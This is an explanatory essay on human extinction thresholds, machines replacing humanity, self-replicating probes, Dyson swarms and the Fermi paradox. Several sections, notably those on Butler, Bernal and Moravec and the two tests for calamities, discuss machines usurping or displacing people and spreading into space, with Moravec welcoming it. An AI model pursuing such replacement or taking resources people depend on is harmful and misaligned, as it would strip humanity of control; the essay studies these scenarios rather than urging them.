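# Could humanity go extinct or be replaced by machines that spread into space?

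## What extinction, replacement and expansion mean here

Human extinction is the death of every human being. An asteroid strike or a very large volcanic eruption could in principle cause it, but humanity has survived those hazards for at least 200,000 years. Most researchers on the subject therefore worry more about things people make: nuclear weapons, engineered diseases and artificial intelligence (AI). AI also raises the possibility that machines might outlast people or push them aside, and then spread through the solar system and on to other stars.

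Civilisational collapse is the loss of industry, states and large-scale trade while some people survive. Extinction is much harder to bring about. In *What is the likelihood that civilizational collapse would directly lead to human extinction?*, Luisa Rodriguez defines collapse more exactly as an event in which nearly all the world's critical systems (industrial farming, water, power, transport, telecommunications, government) produce little or nothing for more than six months. Billions of people could die in such an event and humanity could still recover.

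Replacement is a future in which machines, not humans, hold the resources and make the decisions. People might live on in comfort with no say over how the world is run, or they might be gone. Many accounts assume that the machines are superintelligent, meaning much more capable than humans at nearly every mental task, but they need not be.

Existential risk is the widest of these terms. It means a risk of extinction or of a permanent and drastic loss of humanity's prospects. A collapse is not an existential catastrophe if the survivors rebuild, however many people it kills. Permanent replacement usually counts as one, although a few writers would welcome it.

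### How few survivors would be enough

The U.S. Census Bureau's *World Population Day* (2026) projects a world population of about 8.2 billion in July 2026. A disaster that killed 99.99 per cent of people would leave roughly 820,000 alive, about the population of a fair-sized city. Rodriguez rounds the population to 8 billion and asks how likely extinction would be within about a generation after disasters of different sizes.

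| Share of people killed | Survivors | Other damage assumed | Judgement on extinction |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 4 billion | None | Exceedingly unlikely |
| 90% | 800 million | Wrecked infrastructure, severe climate change | Very unlikely |
| 99.99% | 800,000 | Wrecked infrastructure, temporary climate change | Fairly unlikely |
| 99.999% | 80,000 | None | Less likely than not |
| 99.9999% | 8,000 | None | More likely than not |

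These are one researcher's judgements, and they leave out a slow decline over centuries. Rodriguez expects leftover food and goods to sustain survivors for at least the first year, and perhaps the first decade, and notes that between one and two billion people already feed themselves by subsistence farming. But fitness and supplies may not be enough without local knowledge. Rodriguez cites the Franklin Expedition, in which more than a hundred well-equipped explorers died in the Arctic because they lacked the hunting methods of the local Inuit.

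Most of the optimism comes from how scattered the survivors would be. Suppose 8 million people remain, in 800 groups of 10,000, and each group has a 99 per cent chance of dying out. If the groups' fates are independent, the chance that they all die out is 0.99 to the power of 800, or about 1 in 3,000. But if 99.99 per cent of people died, the 820,000 survivors would form only 82 such groups, and on the same assumptions the chance that they all die out would be 44 per cent.

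The sum also relies on the strong assumption that groups survive or die out independently, and Rodriguez acknowledges that it understates the danger when their chances of survival are linked. Local droughts and epidemics fit the assumption reasonably well, but ten years without a harvest anywhere or an enemy that hunted down survivors would not.

People could also die out after the disaster had passed because too few remained. Biologists define the minimum viable population as the smallest number that can persist for a stated period with a stated probability. In a smaller group, relatives end up having children together, and chance alone can leave too few adults of one sex or too few young people. Published figures for a closed human group range from 80 to 44,000 people, according to *World ships* (2020), a feasibility study of spacecraft that would carry people for many generations.

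Much of this wide spread comes from researchers asking different questions. The anthropologist John Moore thought 80 to 150 people enough for a voyage of a few centuries. *World ships* considers this somewhat too low, because hunter-gatherer bands of that size have always had children with people from other groups. In *Computing the Minimal Crew*, Marin and Beluffi (2018) looked for the bare minimum. They simulated a 6,300-year voyage on which the crew checked its numbers every year, had children only while the ship had room, and avoided inbreeding. Under those rules, a starting crew of 98 always had living descendants at the destination. Under a fixed rule of about two children per woman, a crew of 14,000 died out after some 1,300 years, so in this model the rules mattered more than the starting number. The model leaves out mutation and the random loss of genes, so 98 is a lower bound. The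 anthropologist Cameron Smith, whose estimate of 14,000 to 44,000 is at the top of the range, wanted about 10,000 healthy people to arrive even if a catastrophe struck on the way.

Evidence from real populations points to the low end, with caveats. Hamilton, Walker and Kesler (2014), in *Crash and rebound of indigenous populations in lowland South America*, studied censuses of indigenous societies in Brazil whose populations had crashed after contact with outsiders. The median population at its lowest was 108 people, and most of the groups were growing again within a decade. But the study covers only societies that survived, and about three quarters of those known when Europeans arrived did not. Some of the survivors' growth also came from outsiders joining or groups merging.

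Contact with neighbours seems to matter a lot for a small population's survival. In *Life on the edge*, Blinkhorn, Timbrell and colleagues (2026) cite proposals that foragers need a connected population of several hundred, or even more than 1,000, to last. They estimate that Malta could feed no more than about 170 foragers around 9,000 years ago, and conclude that people lived there for a millennium only because boats kept crossing from Sicily.

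The disagreement matters less for the question of extinction than it might seem. A disaster would have to kill all but one person in 186,000 to leave fewer than 44,000 people, and all but about one in 100 million to leave fewer than 80. A catastrophe could be by far the worst event in history and still leave more survivors than either number.

### Expansion as cause, sequel and protection

Here, "machine expansion" means machines gathering energy and material beyond Earth and using them to make more machines. The purest example is the self-replicating probe, a spacecraft that builds copies of itself from whatever it finds. Such expansion could affect human survival in three ways, and arguments about it often go wrong by switching from one to another.

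Machines could cause human extinction by taking resources that people need. People need farmland, fresh water, breathable air and a narrow range of temperatures. A growing population of machines would need energy and raw materials, and might take the land, sunlight or minerals on which people depend. This could happen without any malice toward people.

Expansion could also follow an extinction that machines didn't cause. If a plague or famine killed everyone, the machines left behind could keep running and eventually spread, but only if they could already operate the mines, factories and power stations they depend on. The date of the disaster therefore matters as much as its size. A plague that would leave only rusting equipment in one decade might leave a successor civilisation if it happened in a later one.

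Expansion could also protect humanity, if people or their records reach other worlds before a catastrophe on Earth. *Minimum Number of Settlers for Survival on Another Planet* starts from this hope and examines how many settlers it would take to do all the necessary work. Earlier studies had looked instead at how many would provide enough genetic diversity. A hundred people may be enough to avoid inbreeding but far too few to make pumps, medicines and computer chips, and a settlement that imports those things would die if Earth stopped sending them. Distance protects well against germs but poorly against hostile machines that can also travel through space. Records are cheaper to send than people, but an archive on Mars would not by itself keep anyone alive.

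### The idea from Butler to Rees

The idea that machines could replace people is older than modern computers. In June 1863, less than four years after Darwin published *On the Origin of Species*, the English writer Samuel Butler sent a letter titled *Darwin Among the Machines* to The Press, a newspaper in Christchurch, New Zealand. He argued that people were building their own successors and would become to machines "what the horse and the dog are to man". The letter is playful, even in its call to destroy every machine at once, but part of its argument is serious. Butler expected machines to treat people kindly because the machines would need them. Until machines could reproduce, they were "entirely dependent upon man", and if mankind died out they would fare as badly as people would without their animals, or worse. He thought self-reproducing machines were very remote, but he noticed that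 human interest pushed towards them.

The British physicist J. D. Bernal brought space into the discussion with *The World, the Flesh & the Devil* (1929). He imagined hollow globes ten miles across, made mostly from asteroids, with twenty or thirty thousand inhabitants each. These colonies would build more globes. As they multiplied, they would compete for sunlight and raw material, until some colony left for another star.

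Bernal also thought that space would suit "mechanized" people better than organic ones, since a body that needs little oxygen or food can do without most of the globe. His successors to humanity are therefore altered humans rather than machines designed from scratch. He thought they might reduce the number of unaltered humans until those who remained were no longer a nuisance. Or they might move to space and leave the Earth to unaltered humans, as a "human zoo" managed so well that its inhabitants wouldn't notice. He gave the general scheme, or something like it, about an even chance.

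In *Mind Children* (1988), Hans Moravec, a roboticist at Carnegie Mellon University, described a world in which humanity has been "usurped by its own artificial progeny", meaning robots, and he looked forward to it. Like Butler, he thought the takeover would be complete once machines could maintain, reproduce and improve themselves without help. In *After Life* (1989), an article adapted from the book, people join in by copying their minds into computers. The resulting civilisation spreads outward from the Sun, "converting nonlife into mind", and stores what life on Earth has learned in databanks across the universe, where Moravec thought it might be safer. In this scenario, replacement, expansion and protection happen together, and whether anyone survives depends on whether a copied mind is still the same person.

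In a 2003 article for Times Higher Education about his book *Our Final Century*, the astronomer Martin Rees worried less about machines than about technology that would give ordinary people the destructive power once confined to the leaders of nuclear states. With "millions of independent fingers on the button", one mistake could kill everyone, though he suspected that such an unstable situation could never arise. He was more hopeful about expansion into space. Objects launched from Earth might seed life elsewhere, through engineered organisms or "exotic machines", and eventually fill the galaxy.

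The terms also blur in Rees's book. Its subtitle refers to a 50-50 threat to humanity's survival, but *A darker future for our pale blue dot* (Tickell, 2003) quotes a sentence from the book that gives "our present civilisation on earth" no better than even odds. That is a forecast about collapse, and a person could accept it while thinking extinction very unlikely.

### Two tests for every case

Moravec guessed that robots would have superb intellectual abilities by about 2030. In December 2026, the mental half of that forecast looks close to right. The strongest AI systems can work alone for hours on software tasks that would take a skilled person a day or more. They have proved theorems that mathematicians had failed to prove for generations, and they do a growing share of the research that produces their successors. No publicly available system is yet far better than people at nearly every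 mental task, so superintelligence is still a prediction. The physical half of the forecast is further behind. People still dig the ore, run the chip factories and repair the power lines, so machines still depend on people, as Butler described in 1863.

Two questions follow from all this, and they apply to every calamity that might end human civilisation.

To make humanity extinct, a cause would have to reach people far from cities, including those in Antarctic stations, on remote islands, in submarines at sea and in sealed shelters. It would also have to reach groups who avoid all contact with the outside world. Hamilton and colleagues report that Brazil's government lists 23 confirmed and 47 possible locations of such groups within its borders. The cause would also have to last long enough, or do enough lasting damage, to prevent the few who escape from rebuilding their numbers. It might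 do this by killing everyone at once, hunting down survivors, or removing something that nobody can live without.

**Would it leave machines able to expand?** Without human help, the machines would have to generate power, make their own spare parts, build new machines and get off the planet. They would also need some goal that expansion serves, because the ability to expand would not be enough to make them do it. If a plague killed everyone while factories still needed workers, production would stop and no machines would spread into space. Machines that ran the whole economy and weren't hostile to people might spread across the galaxy and leave people in something like Bernal's zoo.

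## Sending self-copying machines to other galaxies

Armstrong and Sandberg, then at Oxford University's Future of Humanity Institute, calculated in *Eternity in six hours* (2013) that a civilisation could send self-copying probes to every galaxy still within reach, and that about six hours of the Sun's output would power the launch. They wanted to show how puzzling the absence of alien probes is, and weren't forecasting that anyone would send such probes.

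Armstrong and Sandberg use exploratory engineering: they consider what known physics allows and what people could plausibly build one day. Their argument depends mostly on two assumptions, that people can eventually do on purpose anything that happens in nature and that they can eventually automate any task they can perform. Since cells copy themselves and brains think, Armstrong and Sandberg expect self-copying machines and AI within a few millennia. Factories could then build more factories without human workers, so the size of a project would no longer be an obstacle, even if the project were taking a planet apart.

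### Thirty grams or 500 tonnes

The theory of self-copying machines goes back to the mathematician John von Neumann. In one of his models, which Freitas (1980) describes in *A Self-Reproducing Interstellar Probe*, the machine is a pattern on a grid, made up of a box of 32,000 squares and a tail of 150,000 squares that holds coded instructions. The box follows the instructions to turn the inert squares around it into a second box, then copies the tail and attaches the copy. The instructions describe only the box, so they don't have to describe themselves. Mathematicians have since proved that a self-replicating machine can exist, but building one has turned out to be harder, according to Andreas Hein and Stephen Baxter's *Artificial Intelligence for Interstellar Travel* (2018).

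Freitas sketched a metal version of such a machine. A 443-tonne package of robots lands on a small moon of a planet like Jupiter. Over 500 years it grows into a factory of 346,000 tonnes, and over the next 500 the factory builds one new starship. The ship weighs 10.7 million tonnes, about 94 per cent of it fusion fuel from the planet's atmosphere. The work takes thirteen kinds of robot, including miners, metallurgists, assemblers and inspectors. Freitas calculated that the original package would need 390,000 years to build a starship without first growing into a factory.

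Armstrong and Sandberg take 500 tonnes from this design as an upper limit on the mass of a replicator, the part of the probe that copies itself. They call Freitas's assumptions extraordinarily conservative, but Freitas said he was showing that such a probe was plausible and had not drawn up blueprints. He also assumed a tenfold improvement on 1980 space and manufacturing technology. The upper limit therefore holds only if his factory would work.

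Armstrong and Sandberg's main calculation uses a replicator of just 30 grams, about a seventeen-millionth of that. They support this figure with examples from biology. A bacterium weighing less than a trillionth of a gram can copy itself, and a one-gram acorn uses sunlight to grow into an oak, which they compare to a huge factory for making acorns. A few grams of storage as dense as DNA would hold the blueprints. But an acorn falls on soil that already contains water and nutrients, and oak trees don't make mirrors, computers or nuclear rockets. *Galactic exploration by directed Self-Replicating Probes* (2012) warns against picturing a replicator as a kind of bacterium. It predicts a collection of different machines that can together copy the whole set, which is much closer to Freitas's factory.

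The six-hour figure assumes that each replicator weighs 30 grams, which is a guess about what technology might someday achieve. With 500-tonne replicators, the same launch would take 11,400 years of the Sun's output.

### Taking Mercury apart

The energy would come from a Dyson swarm, a large number of orbiting solar collectors that capture much of a star's output. Armstrong and Sandberg propose building it from material mined on Mercury. Robots would start with one square kilometre of solar panels on the planet's surface. A tenth of the power would go into launching rock and metal into space, which takes about nine million joules per kilogram. Half of that material would become collectors, which take five years to make and put in place. The collectors would beam power back to Mercury to speed up the mining.

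A rough calculation shows how fast the collecting area would grow. Sunlight at Mercury's distance carries about 9,000 watts per square metre. If a third of it reaches the mine as useful power, the first square kilometre of collector supplies 3 billion watts, enough to launch some 5 million tonnes of material in five years. Half of that material, at the design's 4 kilograms per square metre, makes nearly 700 square kilometres of new collector. About six such rounds would produce enough to surround the Sun. In Armstrong and Sandberg's full model, mining uses up Mercury in 31 years, with most of the planet removed in the last four.

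The miners, refineries and launchers would also have to multiply nearly 700-fold every five years, or double about every six months, but Freitas's factory doubles about every 52 years. NASA researchers planned a lunar factory that would start from a 100-ton "seed" and use only local materials, according to the National Space Society's *1982 Self Replicating Lunar Factory* (2017). *Design Limits on Large Space Stations* (2024) reports that it would copy itself in a year. Growing from one square kilometre to a full swarm requires about 55 doublings, which would take 55 years at NASA's pace and about 2,900 at Freitas's. The figure of 31 years could easily be too low by a factor of a hundred, though even 2,900 years is short compared with a journey between galaxies.

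A finished swarm would need constant steering. If its collectors drifted into random orbits, each would typically hit another within about one orbit, or 88 days at Mercury's distance. *Ground to Dust* (2025) and *Dust to Dust* (2026) both conclude that collisions would destroy an unguided swarm. Armstrong and Sandberg reply that the collectors would have enough spare power to steer. *Stellar engines and Dyson bubbles can be stable* (2026) identifies some orbits that stay stable without steering, and suggests stacking them in parallel planes to reduce collisions.

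Where to build the swarm is also debatable. *Viability of a Dyson Swarm as a Form of Dyson Sphere* (2021) favors building from Mars, which rockets reach sooner, although collectors that far from the Sun would have to be much larger. These problems would not prevent the launch, because a partial swarm would be enough. A swarm that caught a ten-thousandth as much sunlight would take about seven years to collect the energy, instead of six hours.

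### Stopping at the other end

Fixed launchers would fire the probes, so the probes wouldn't need fuel to accelerate. Armstrong and Sandberg suggest electromagnetic guns, lasers or particle beams, and assume that half the energy ends up in the probe. They don't work out the launcher's size. A gun that accelerated a probe to half the speed of light at 1,000 times Earth's gravity would need a barrel about 9.5 times as long as the distance from the Earth to the Sun, so beams look more practical.

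Each probe has to carry its own brakes. The relativistic rocket equation gives the mass of rocket that this takes:

Δv = c · tanh((Isp/c) · ln(m₀/m₁))

Here Δv is the change in speed, c is the speed of light, m₀ is the mass before braking and m₁ is the mass afterwards. Isp/c is roughly the exhaust speed as a fraction of c, and it depends on how much of the fuel's mass the engine turns into energy. For fission it is 0.0397. The hyperbolic tangent, tanh, never reaches 1, so Δv is always less than c.

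Stopping from half the speed of light requires a Δv/c of 0.5, whose inverse hyperbolic tangent is 0.549. Dividing 0.549 by 0.0397 gives 13.84, the natural logarithm of m₀/m₁, so the ratio is about 1.02 million. Every gram that arrives needs about a tonne at the start, and a 30-gram replicator needs about 31 tonnes.

The mass of the rocket needed to stop a payload rises steeply with the payload's speed. A fission rocket that could bring the same 30 grams to a stop from 80 per cent of light speed would weigh 32 million tonnes, and one that could do so from 99 per cent would weigh more than Jupiter. Armstrong and Sandberg therefore choose a suitable speed for each type of engine, and round the masses up.

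| Braking | Launch speed (share of light speed) | Launch mass, 30 g replicator | Galaxies in reach | Probes per galaxy | Launch time, 30 g replicator | Launch time, 500-tonne replicator |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fission | 50% | 35 tonnes | 116 million | 2 | 30 minutes | 938 years |
| Fusion | 80% | 15 tonnes | 762 million | 2 | 6 hours | 11,400 years |
| Antimatter | 99% | 5 kg | 4.1 billion | 40 | 2.3 hours | 4,390 years |
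| None | 99% | 1 kg | 4.1 billion | 40 | 24 minutes | 754 years |

The times are how long a full swarm would take to supply the energy, not launch schedules. Probes without brakes would rely on the expansion of the universe to slow them down relative to their targets, which works only for the most distant galaxies. Antimatter requires the least mass, but it would first have to be manufactured, and the 2.3 hours includes the time needed to supply the energy for that.

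Armstrong and Sandberg concede that the efficiency of fission may be their least conservative assumption. They assume that a rocket can extract 90 per cent of the energy theoretically available in its uranium, although reactor designs of the time could extract only a little over 50 per cent. At 50 per cent, the rocket's starting mass rises from 31 tonnes to about 3,400.

The rocket would also have a problem at the end of the burn, when it should have consumed its own engine as propellant and left only the 30 grams. A chain reaction dies out below a critical mass, which is about 50 kilograms for a bare sphere of uranium-235 and hundreds of grams even in the best conditions. If 30 kilograms had to arrive instead of 30 grams, the probe's starting mass would be 31,000 tonnes. A fission fleet for 500-tonne replicators would need about 40,000 times as much uranium as Armstrong and Sandberg think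 Mercury contains, so the 938 years in the table is not realistic.

Dust determines how many probes to send. At 99 per cent of light speed, a grain weighing 1.5 billionths of a gram strikes with the energy of a grenade, and Armstrong and Sandberg assume that anything larger destroys the probe. To get one survivor, they would launch e^(dAρ) probes, where d is the distance, A is the probe's cross-section and ρ is the density of dangerous grains. For the farthest galaxies this comes to 31, which they round up to 40. With ten times as much dust, the number would be about 700 trillion. They think that much dust would make it hard to get beyond the Local Group, the small cluster of galaxies that includes our own. But by their formula, two or three probes would still be enough to reach a galaxy 300 million light years away, even with that much dust.

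Armstrong and Sandberg also assume that the probe is packed tightly for the cruise, with a cross-section of one square centimetre. A 35-tonne rod of solid uranium that thin would be 18 kilometres long. A shorter, wider probe would hit more dust, and losses rise exponentially with cross-sectional area unless shielding helps. Dust is so much thicker inside galaxies that they doubt whether probes could set off directly from the Sun, and they suggest staging posts outside the Milky Way.

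The energy argument still holds if the fleet has to be much heavier, since a fission fleet a hundred times heavier would need about two days of sunlight instead of half an hour. But the argument depends on the replicators working.

### Whether a machine can make all its own parts

Borgue and Hein (2020), in *Near-Term Self-replicating Probes*, assessed which of its own parts a small spacecraft could make from asteroid material with current or near-term technology. Their probe weighs about 70 kilograms and could print its frame, antennas and mechanical parts in metal, which make up roughly 70 per cent of its mass. Chips, sensors, solar cells, wiring and laser optics would come from Earth, and the copying would stop when the supply ran out.

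The missing 30 per cent is hard because the machines that make electronics are heavier and more complicated than the electronics. *Self-sustaining living habitats in extraterrestrial environments* (2024) points out that refining silicon for chips begins at more than 700°C, and that the later steps need sterile, tightly controlled conditions and elaborate quality checks. Freitas faced the same problem in 1980, when he calculated that the robots needed to make his factory's computers would weigh about 700 tonnes, more than the whole landing package. His solution was to send far fewer robots and have half of them do nothing but copy themselves for the first 267 years.

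Alex Ellery, a space engineer at Carleton University in Canada, argues in *Self-replicating probes are imminent* (2022) that every robot is an arrangement of electric motors controlled by a computer. A machine that could make motors and electronics from local rock could therefore make any other machine, including a copy of itself. Ellery proposes using vacuum tubes instead of chips, because they need no clean room and only a handful of materials, such as tungsten, nickel and glass.

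Ellery's group had 3D-printed a motor, although it still needed some assembly by hand, and had used an earlier motor to fold two hinged panels into place. It had not yet printed a vacuum tube. It has also extracted aluminium from imitation lunar soil and printed hardware with it, according to the newsletter Planetary Perspectives' *Cosmic Clue*. This is real progress, but "imminent" is an optimistic description of a programme whose electronics did not yet exist. Vacuum tubes are also bulky. Even at a gram per tube, a computer with as many tubes as a modern chip has transistors would weigh thousands of tonnes. Ellery hopes that analogue circuits modelled on the brain will need far fewer tubes.

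Software was once the other main obstacle. Borgue and Hein listed AI, 3D printing and asteroid mining as the three technologies holding back self-replication, and AI has since advanced much faster than the other two. Ellery (2025), in *Technosignatures of Self-Replicating Probes in the Solar System*, doubts that large language models will run a self-replicating machine, because they have no senses or limbs with which to learn about the physical world. That may be true of language models alone, but the objection about chips is stronger, because an AI that could design and operate a factory would still have to obtain one.

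Others would put off complete self-copying. Philip Metzger and colleagues proposed that robots on the Moon start by building machines about as advanced as those of the eighteenth century, then improve them with further deliveries from Earth. *Design Limits on Large Space Stations* reports their conclusion that a self-replicating industry could be running within a few decades. *Reframing AGI Confrontation with Off Earth Autonomy* (2026) predicts a similar path, with machines relying on Earth for precision parts at first and gradually less. This seems the most believable route, but during the build-up, a catastrophe that shut down Earth's factories would stop the machines as well.

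### Copying errors and very long flights

Self-copying machines could also fail gradually. If each copy contains a few mistakes, later generations inherit them and add their own, until the probes stop working. Ellery answers that probes can carry several copies of their instructions and use error-correcting codes, and that filling the galaxy takes only about 24 generations. Armstrong and Sandberg's plan reaches nearly every star in two or three generations, because it aims a probe directly at every target. In Freitas's design, the robots keep six copies of the plans, three in vaults on the far side of the moon. The computers compare two copies and check a third if the two differ.

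This is a convincing answer for instructions, but hardware is more difficult because a worn tool makes bad parts even from a perfect blueprint. Freitas added robots to check the other robots' output, and allowed for 154,000 tonnes of workshops and spares over 500 years, nearly half the mass of the factory.

A probe's engine would have to start after a flight longer than any test anyone has run. Reaching the Andromeda galaxy, 2.5 million light years away, would take five million years at half the speed of light, and reaching the farthest targets would take billions. Some fuels would decay on the way. Uranium-235 has a half-life of about 700 million years, so a fission probe that arrived after 2.8 billion years would have a sixteenth of its fuel left. The fusion design burns deuterium and tritium, and tritium has a half-life of 12 years. It decays into helium-3, which also fuses with deuterium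 but only at higher temperatures, so the probe would need a different engine.

Most of these problems are smaller within the Milky Way, where probes travelling at a tenth of the speed of light could reach the nearest stars in decades and find new material at each stop. Ivliev (2026) estimates in *Autonomous AI-Cosmoindustry and the Quiet Expansion Filter* that probes could cross the galaxy's disc in about ten million years at one per cent of the speed of light. Spreading through one galaxy is therefore much more plausible than reaching every galaxy.

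### What exists in 2026

So far the results are modest. Borgue and Hein note that astronauts have had a plastics printer on the International Space Station since 2016, and that the Japanese probe Hayabusa2 and the American probe OSIRIS-REx have collected material from asteroids. *Sustained Habitation Beyond Earth* (2026) treats robotic assembly on Earth and the printing of plastic and metal in space as separate starting points, and judges that combining them to make a limited range of products is a credible project for the next few decades. An industry that ran unattended would need more, including ways to restore the precision of its own machines.

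How much a self-copying factory could produce is also uncertain. One proposed set of equipment would make 24.5 tonnes of parts a year in the best case, but only 2.2 tonnes with slower printers, less time in sunlight and a fifth of the parts rejected. At that lower rate, the factory would take about ten times as long to copy itself.

On paper, the computing industry's plans are far bigger. Ivliev, an independent researcher, has collected the announcements:

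- In March 2026 SpaceX, Tesla and xAI announced Terafab, a chip factory in Austin, Texas. Their target is a terawatt of AI computing capacity a year, about 80 per cent of it for use in orbit.
- In June SpaceX presented AI1, a data-centre satellite with an average computing load of about 120 kilowatts, ahead of a filing with the US communications regulator for up to a million of them.
- Google and Blue Origin have disclosed orbital computing projects of their own.

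Ivliev treats all of these as commercial ambitions that engineers have yet to validate. The earliest target is to add a gigawatt of computing in space per year by the end of 2027, which would require more than 8,000 satellites of AI1's size each year. Adding a terawatt per year would require more than 8 million.

Even if the companies met every target, the satellites would still depend on Earth's industry. The long-range vision includes making solar panels and radiators on the Moon and launching satellites from there with an electromagnetic catapult, but Ivliev mentions no lunar chip factory. If Terafab closed, the satellites in orbit would run until they wore out, and nothing would replace them.

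### Why machines travel better than people

The obstacles above mostly concern building the machines, which have large advantages over people on the journey itself. They don't need air, food or company, and they can shut down for the cruise. Whoever launches them can send hundreds and lose most of them. Centauri Dreams' *Future AI* (2019) quotes the theorist Robert Bradbury, who thought that only minds made of pure information could have enough backup copies to tolerate the hazards of space. He was speculating, but machines would clearly weigh less than a crewed ship. Armstrong and Sandberg point out that a ship carrying human couples and a factory would also count as a self-copying probe. Its passengers would bring their social problems with them, and it would weigh thousands of tonnes.

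Armstrong and Sandberg imagine a humanity with a "collective burning desire" to spread, but their calculations would give the same results whether the machines' makers were alive and well on Earth or had died long ago. A complete Dyson swarm at Mercury's distance would leave the Earth in darkness. To keep it lit, the builders would have to choose to leave a gap, though this would lose them very little energy because the Earth catches less than a billionth of the Sun's light.

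## What the empty sky says about machine expansion

If self-copying machines can spread from star to star, another civilisation's machines could have done so already. The Milky Way is about 13 billion years old, and probes travelling at a tenth of the speed of light could cross it in about a million years. Vidal, Fields and colleagues (2026) calculate in *The Search for Technosignatures* that a civilisation moving at that speed could have crossed the galaxy 4,500 times since the Earth formed. Yet nobody has found an alien machine on Earth or anywhere else.

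The Fermi paradox is the tension between the many places where intelligent life could have arisen and the absence of any sign of it. The physicist Enrico Fermi raised it over lunch in 1950, when he asked where everybody was. Mills, Macalady and colleagues (2024), in *A reassessment of the "hard-steps" model for the evolution of intelligent life*, point out that people often confuse the paradox with the "Great Silence", the failure to detect signals from elsewhere. A silent radio sky is weak evidence about expanding machines, because astronomers may have pointed their telescopes the wrong way, but machines that filled the galaxy would have come here.

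Michael Hart in 1975, and Frank Tipler in his 1980 article "Extraterrestrial intelligent beings do not exist", used this to argue that no other advanced civilisation has ever existed in the galaxy. They reasoned that any such civilisation would eventually have launched self-copying probes, which would have reached the solar system by now, and that no such probes are here.

The astronomers Carl Sagan and William Newman objected in 1983 that aliens might have deliberately left the solar system alone, that some civilisations might build machines to hunt down the probes, and that expansion might be patchy and leave large gaps. David Kipping, an astronomer at Columbia University, answers these points in *The Cosmological Hart-Tipler Conjecture* (2026). A policy of leaving us alone would have to hold across the whole galaxy. In Duncan Forgan's simulations, hunters generally didn't reduce the number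 of probes by much. Settlers who want pleasant planets might leave gaps, but machines could use a wider range of places. These are good answers, but the claim that every advanced civilisation would launch probes is still an assumption.

### How few launches would fill the universe

Kipping extends the argument from one galaxy to all of them. In the model, a galaxy is either untouched or filled, and a filled galaxy stays filled. The model has three adjustable numbers: how often a galaxy launches a wave of expansion, how fast the waves travel, and when the first ones could have started. If the universe were not expanding, the average number of waves to have reached any one galaxy would be

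X ≈ λT + πnλu³T⁴/3

and the filled share of the universe would be 1 − e^(−X). Here λ (lambda) is the launch rate per galaxy, T is the time since launches became possible, n is the number of galaxies per unit of volume and u is the speed of the waves.

The term λT covers waves that start in the galaxy itself, and the rest covers waves from outside. A wave launched a time s ago has travelled a distance u·s, so it could have come from any of the 4πn(us)³/3 galaxies within that distance. Multiplying that number by λ and integrating over s from zero to T gives πnλu³T⁴/3. If launches are random and independent, the chance that no wave has arrived is e^(−X).

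Kipping assumes one galaxy per 100 cubic megaparsecs (a megaparsec is 3.26 million light years). If waves travel at a tenth of light speed and have 9.3 billion years to spread, the formula shows that half the universe would be filled if about one galaxy in 350,000 had ever launched a wave. Almost every filled galaxy would have been filled by a wave from another galaxy. Kipping's full calculation allows for the expansion of the universe. Galaxies used to be closer together, so early waves would have reached more of them, and even fewer launches would be needed.

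| Wave speed | Earliest launch, after the Big Bang | Launches that fill half the universe |
|---|---|---|
| 10% of light speed | 7.3 billion years | 1 per 240,000 galaxies |
| 10% of light speed | 4.5 billion years | 1 per million galaxies |
| Close to light speed | 4.5 billion years | 1 per billion galaxies |

The earlier start allows 4.5 billion years for a civilisation to develop, which is how long it took on Earth. The later one adds 2.8 billion years for rocky planets to form, based on the five small planets astronomers have found around Kepler-444, a star about 11 billion years old. Speed matters most because the formula cubes it, so waves ten times as fast need only a thousandth as many launches to fill the same share of the universe. Near the tipping point, ten times as many launches would raise the filled share from a half to 99.9 per cent.

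The result limits only the launch rate, which combines how often civilisations arise with how often they send out machines that never stop spreading. A very low rate could mean that civilisations hardly ever arise, that they die out early, or that they choose not to expand. The calculation also assumes that machines can travel between galaxies, which is much harder than crossing one. If they can't, only Hart and Tipler's original argument about the Milky Way still applies.

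### Why our own existence is a biased sample

If expanding machines leave no room for new civilisations in the places they take, anyone who wonders about aliens must live in an untouched region, whether such regions make up nearly all of the universe or a tiny fraction of it. We therefore can't infer from our own untouched surroundings how much of the universe machines have taken. Similarly, everyone at a regimental reunion survived the war, however many of their comrades died. Philosophers call this an observer selection effect.

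Researchers disagree about how to account for the fact that we could have arisen only in a region that expanding machines had not reached. Under the self-sampling assumption, people should reason as if they were picked at random from all the observers who actually exist. Kipping explains that our existence in an untouched region then gives almost no information about how much of the universe is filled. The self-indication assumption favours theories in which more observers exist. Kipping supposes that civilisations and launches become more common together. Few launches would mean few civilisations, while many would leave little room for new ones, so the number of observers is proportional to λe^(−X). Here λ is the launch rate, X is proportional to λ, and e^(−X) is the fraction of the universe left unfilled. The number of observers peaks at X = 1, when 63 per cent of the universe is filled.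 Under the self-indication assumption, our existence is therefore some evidence that expanding machines are common.

The choice can change the answer considerably. Anthropic's AI model Claude built a statistical model of the problem for the academic Ethan Mollick, and published it as *Where is everybody?* (2026). Taking our existence as given, Claude puts the chance that humanity is alone in the Milky Way, with nobody on the way from another galaxy, at 73 per cent. The figure drops to 54 per cent for someone who reasons as a random member of all civilisations. Under the assumptions behind other well-known views, it ranges from 13 to 94 per cent.

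Speed also biases what we see in the sky, because the faster an expanding civilisation's machines travel, the sooner they arrive after its light. Ignoring the expansion of the universe, machines setting out from 100 million light years away at a tenth of light speed would be visible for 900 million years before they reached us. At 99 per cent of light speed, they would be visible for only about one million years. An empty sky is therefore decent evidence against slow, conspicuous expansion but poor evidence against fast expansion.

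### Grabby aliens and the hard steps

This effect is central to the "grabby aliens" model of the economist Robin Hanson and three co-authors. *If Loud Aliens Explain Human Earliness, Quiet Aliens Are Also Rare* (Hanson, Martin et al., 2021) defines grabby civilisations as ones that expand at a common speed, visibly change the regions they hold, prevent others from arising there, and last until another grabby civilisation displaces them.

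Hanson and colleagues want to explain why humanity appeared so early. They start from physicist Brandon Carter's 1983 model, in which evolution has to pass several "hard steps", each of which would usually take much longer than a planet stays habitable. The chance of completing n such steps within a time t is proportional to tⁿ. With six steps, a planet that stays habitable ten times as long has a million times the chance. The Sun will shine steadily for about ten billion years in total, but the smallest stars last for trillions, so most civilisations should arise around small stars in the distant future. Hanson and colleagues calculate that over 99 per cent of advanced life should appear after today, unless there were fewer than three hard steps and no planet stays habitable for more than 50 billion years.

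"If Loud Aliens Explain Human Earliness, Quiet Aliens Are Also Rare" proposes that we arrived early because grabby civilisations will eventually take all the available space, and a civilisation like ours has to arise before then. The paper infers that grabby civilisations expand very fast from the fact that we see none in the sky. Its fitted model estimates that they already control 40 to 50 per cent of the universe and that our descendants could meet one in 200 million to 2 billion years. Because the empty sky is one of the model's inputs, it can't count as evidence that the model is right.

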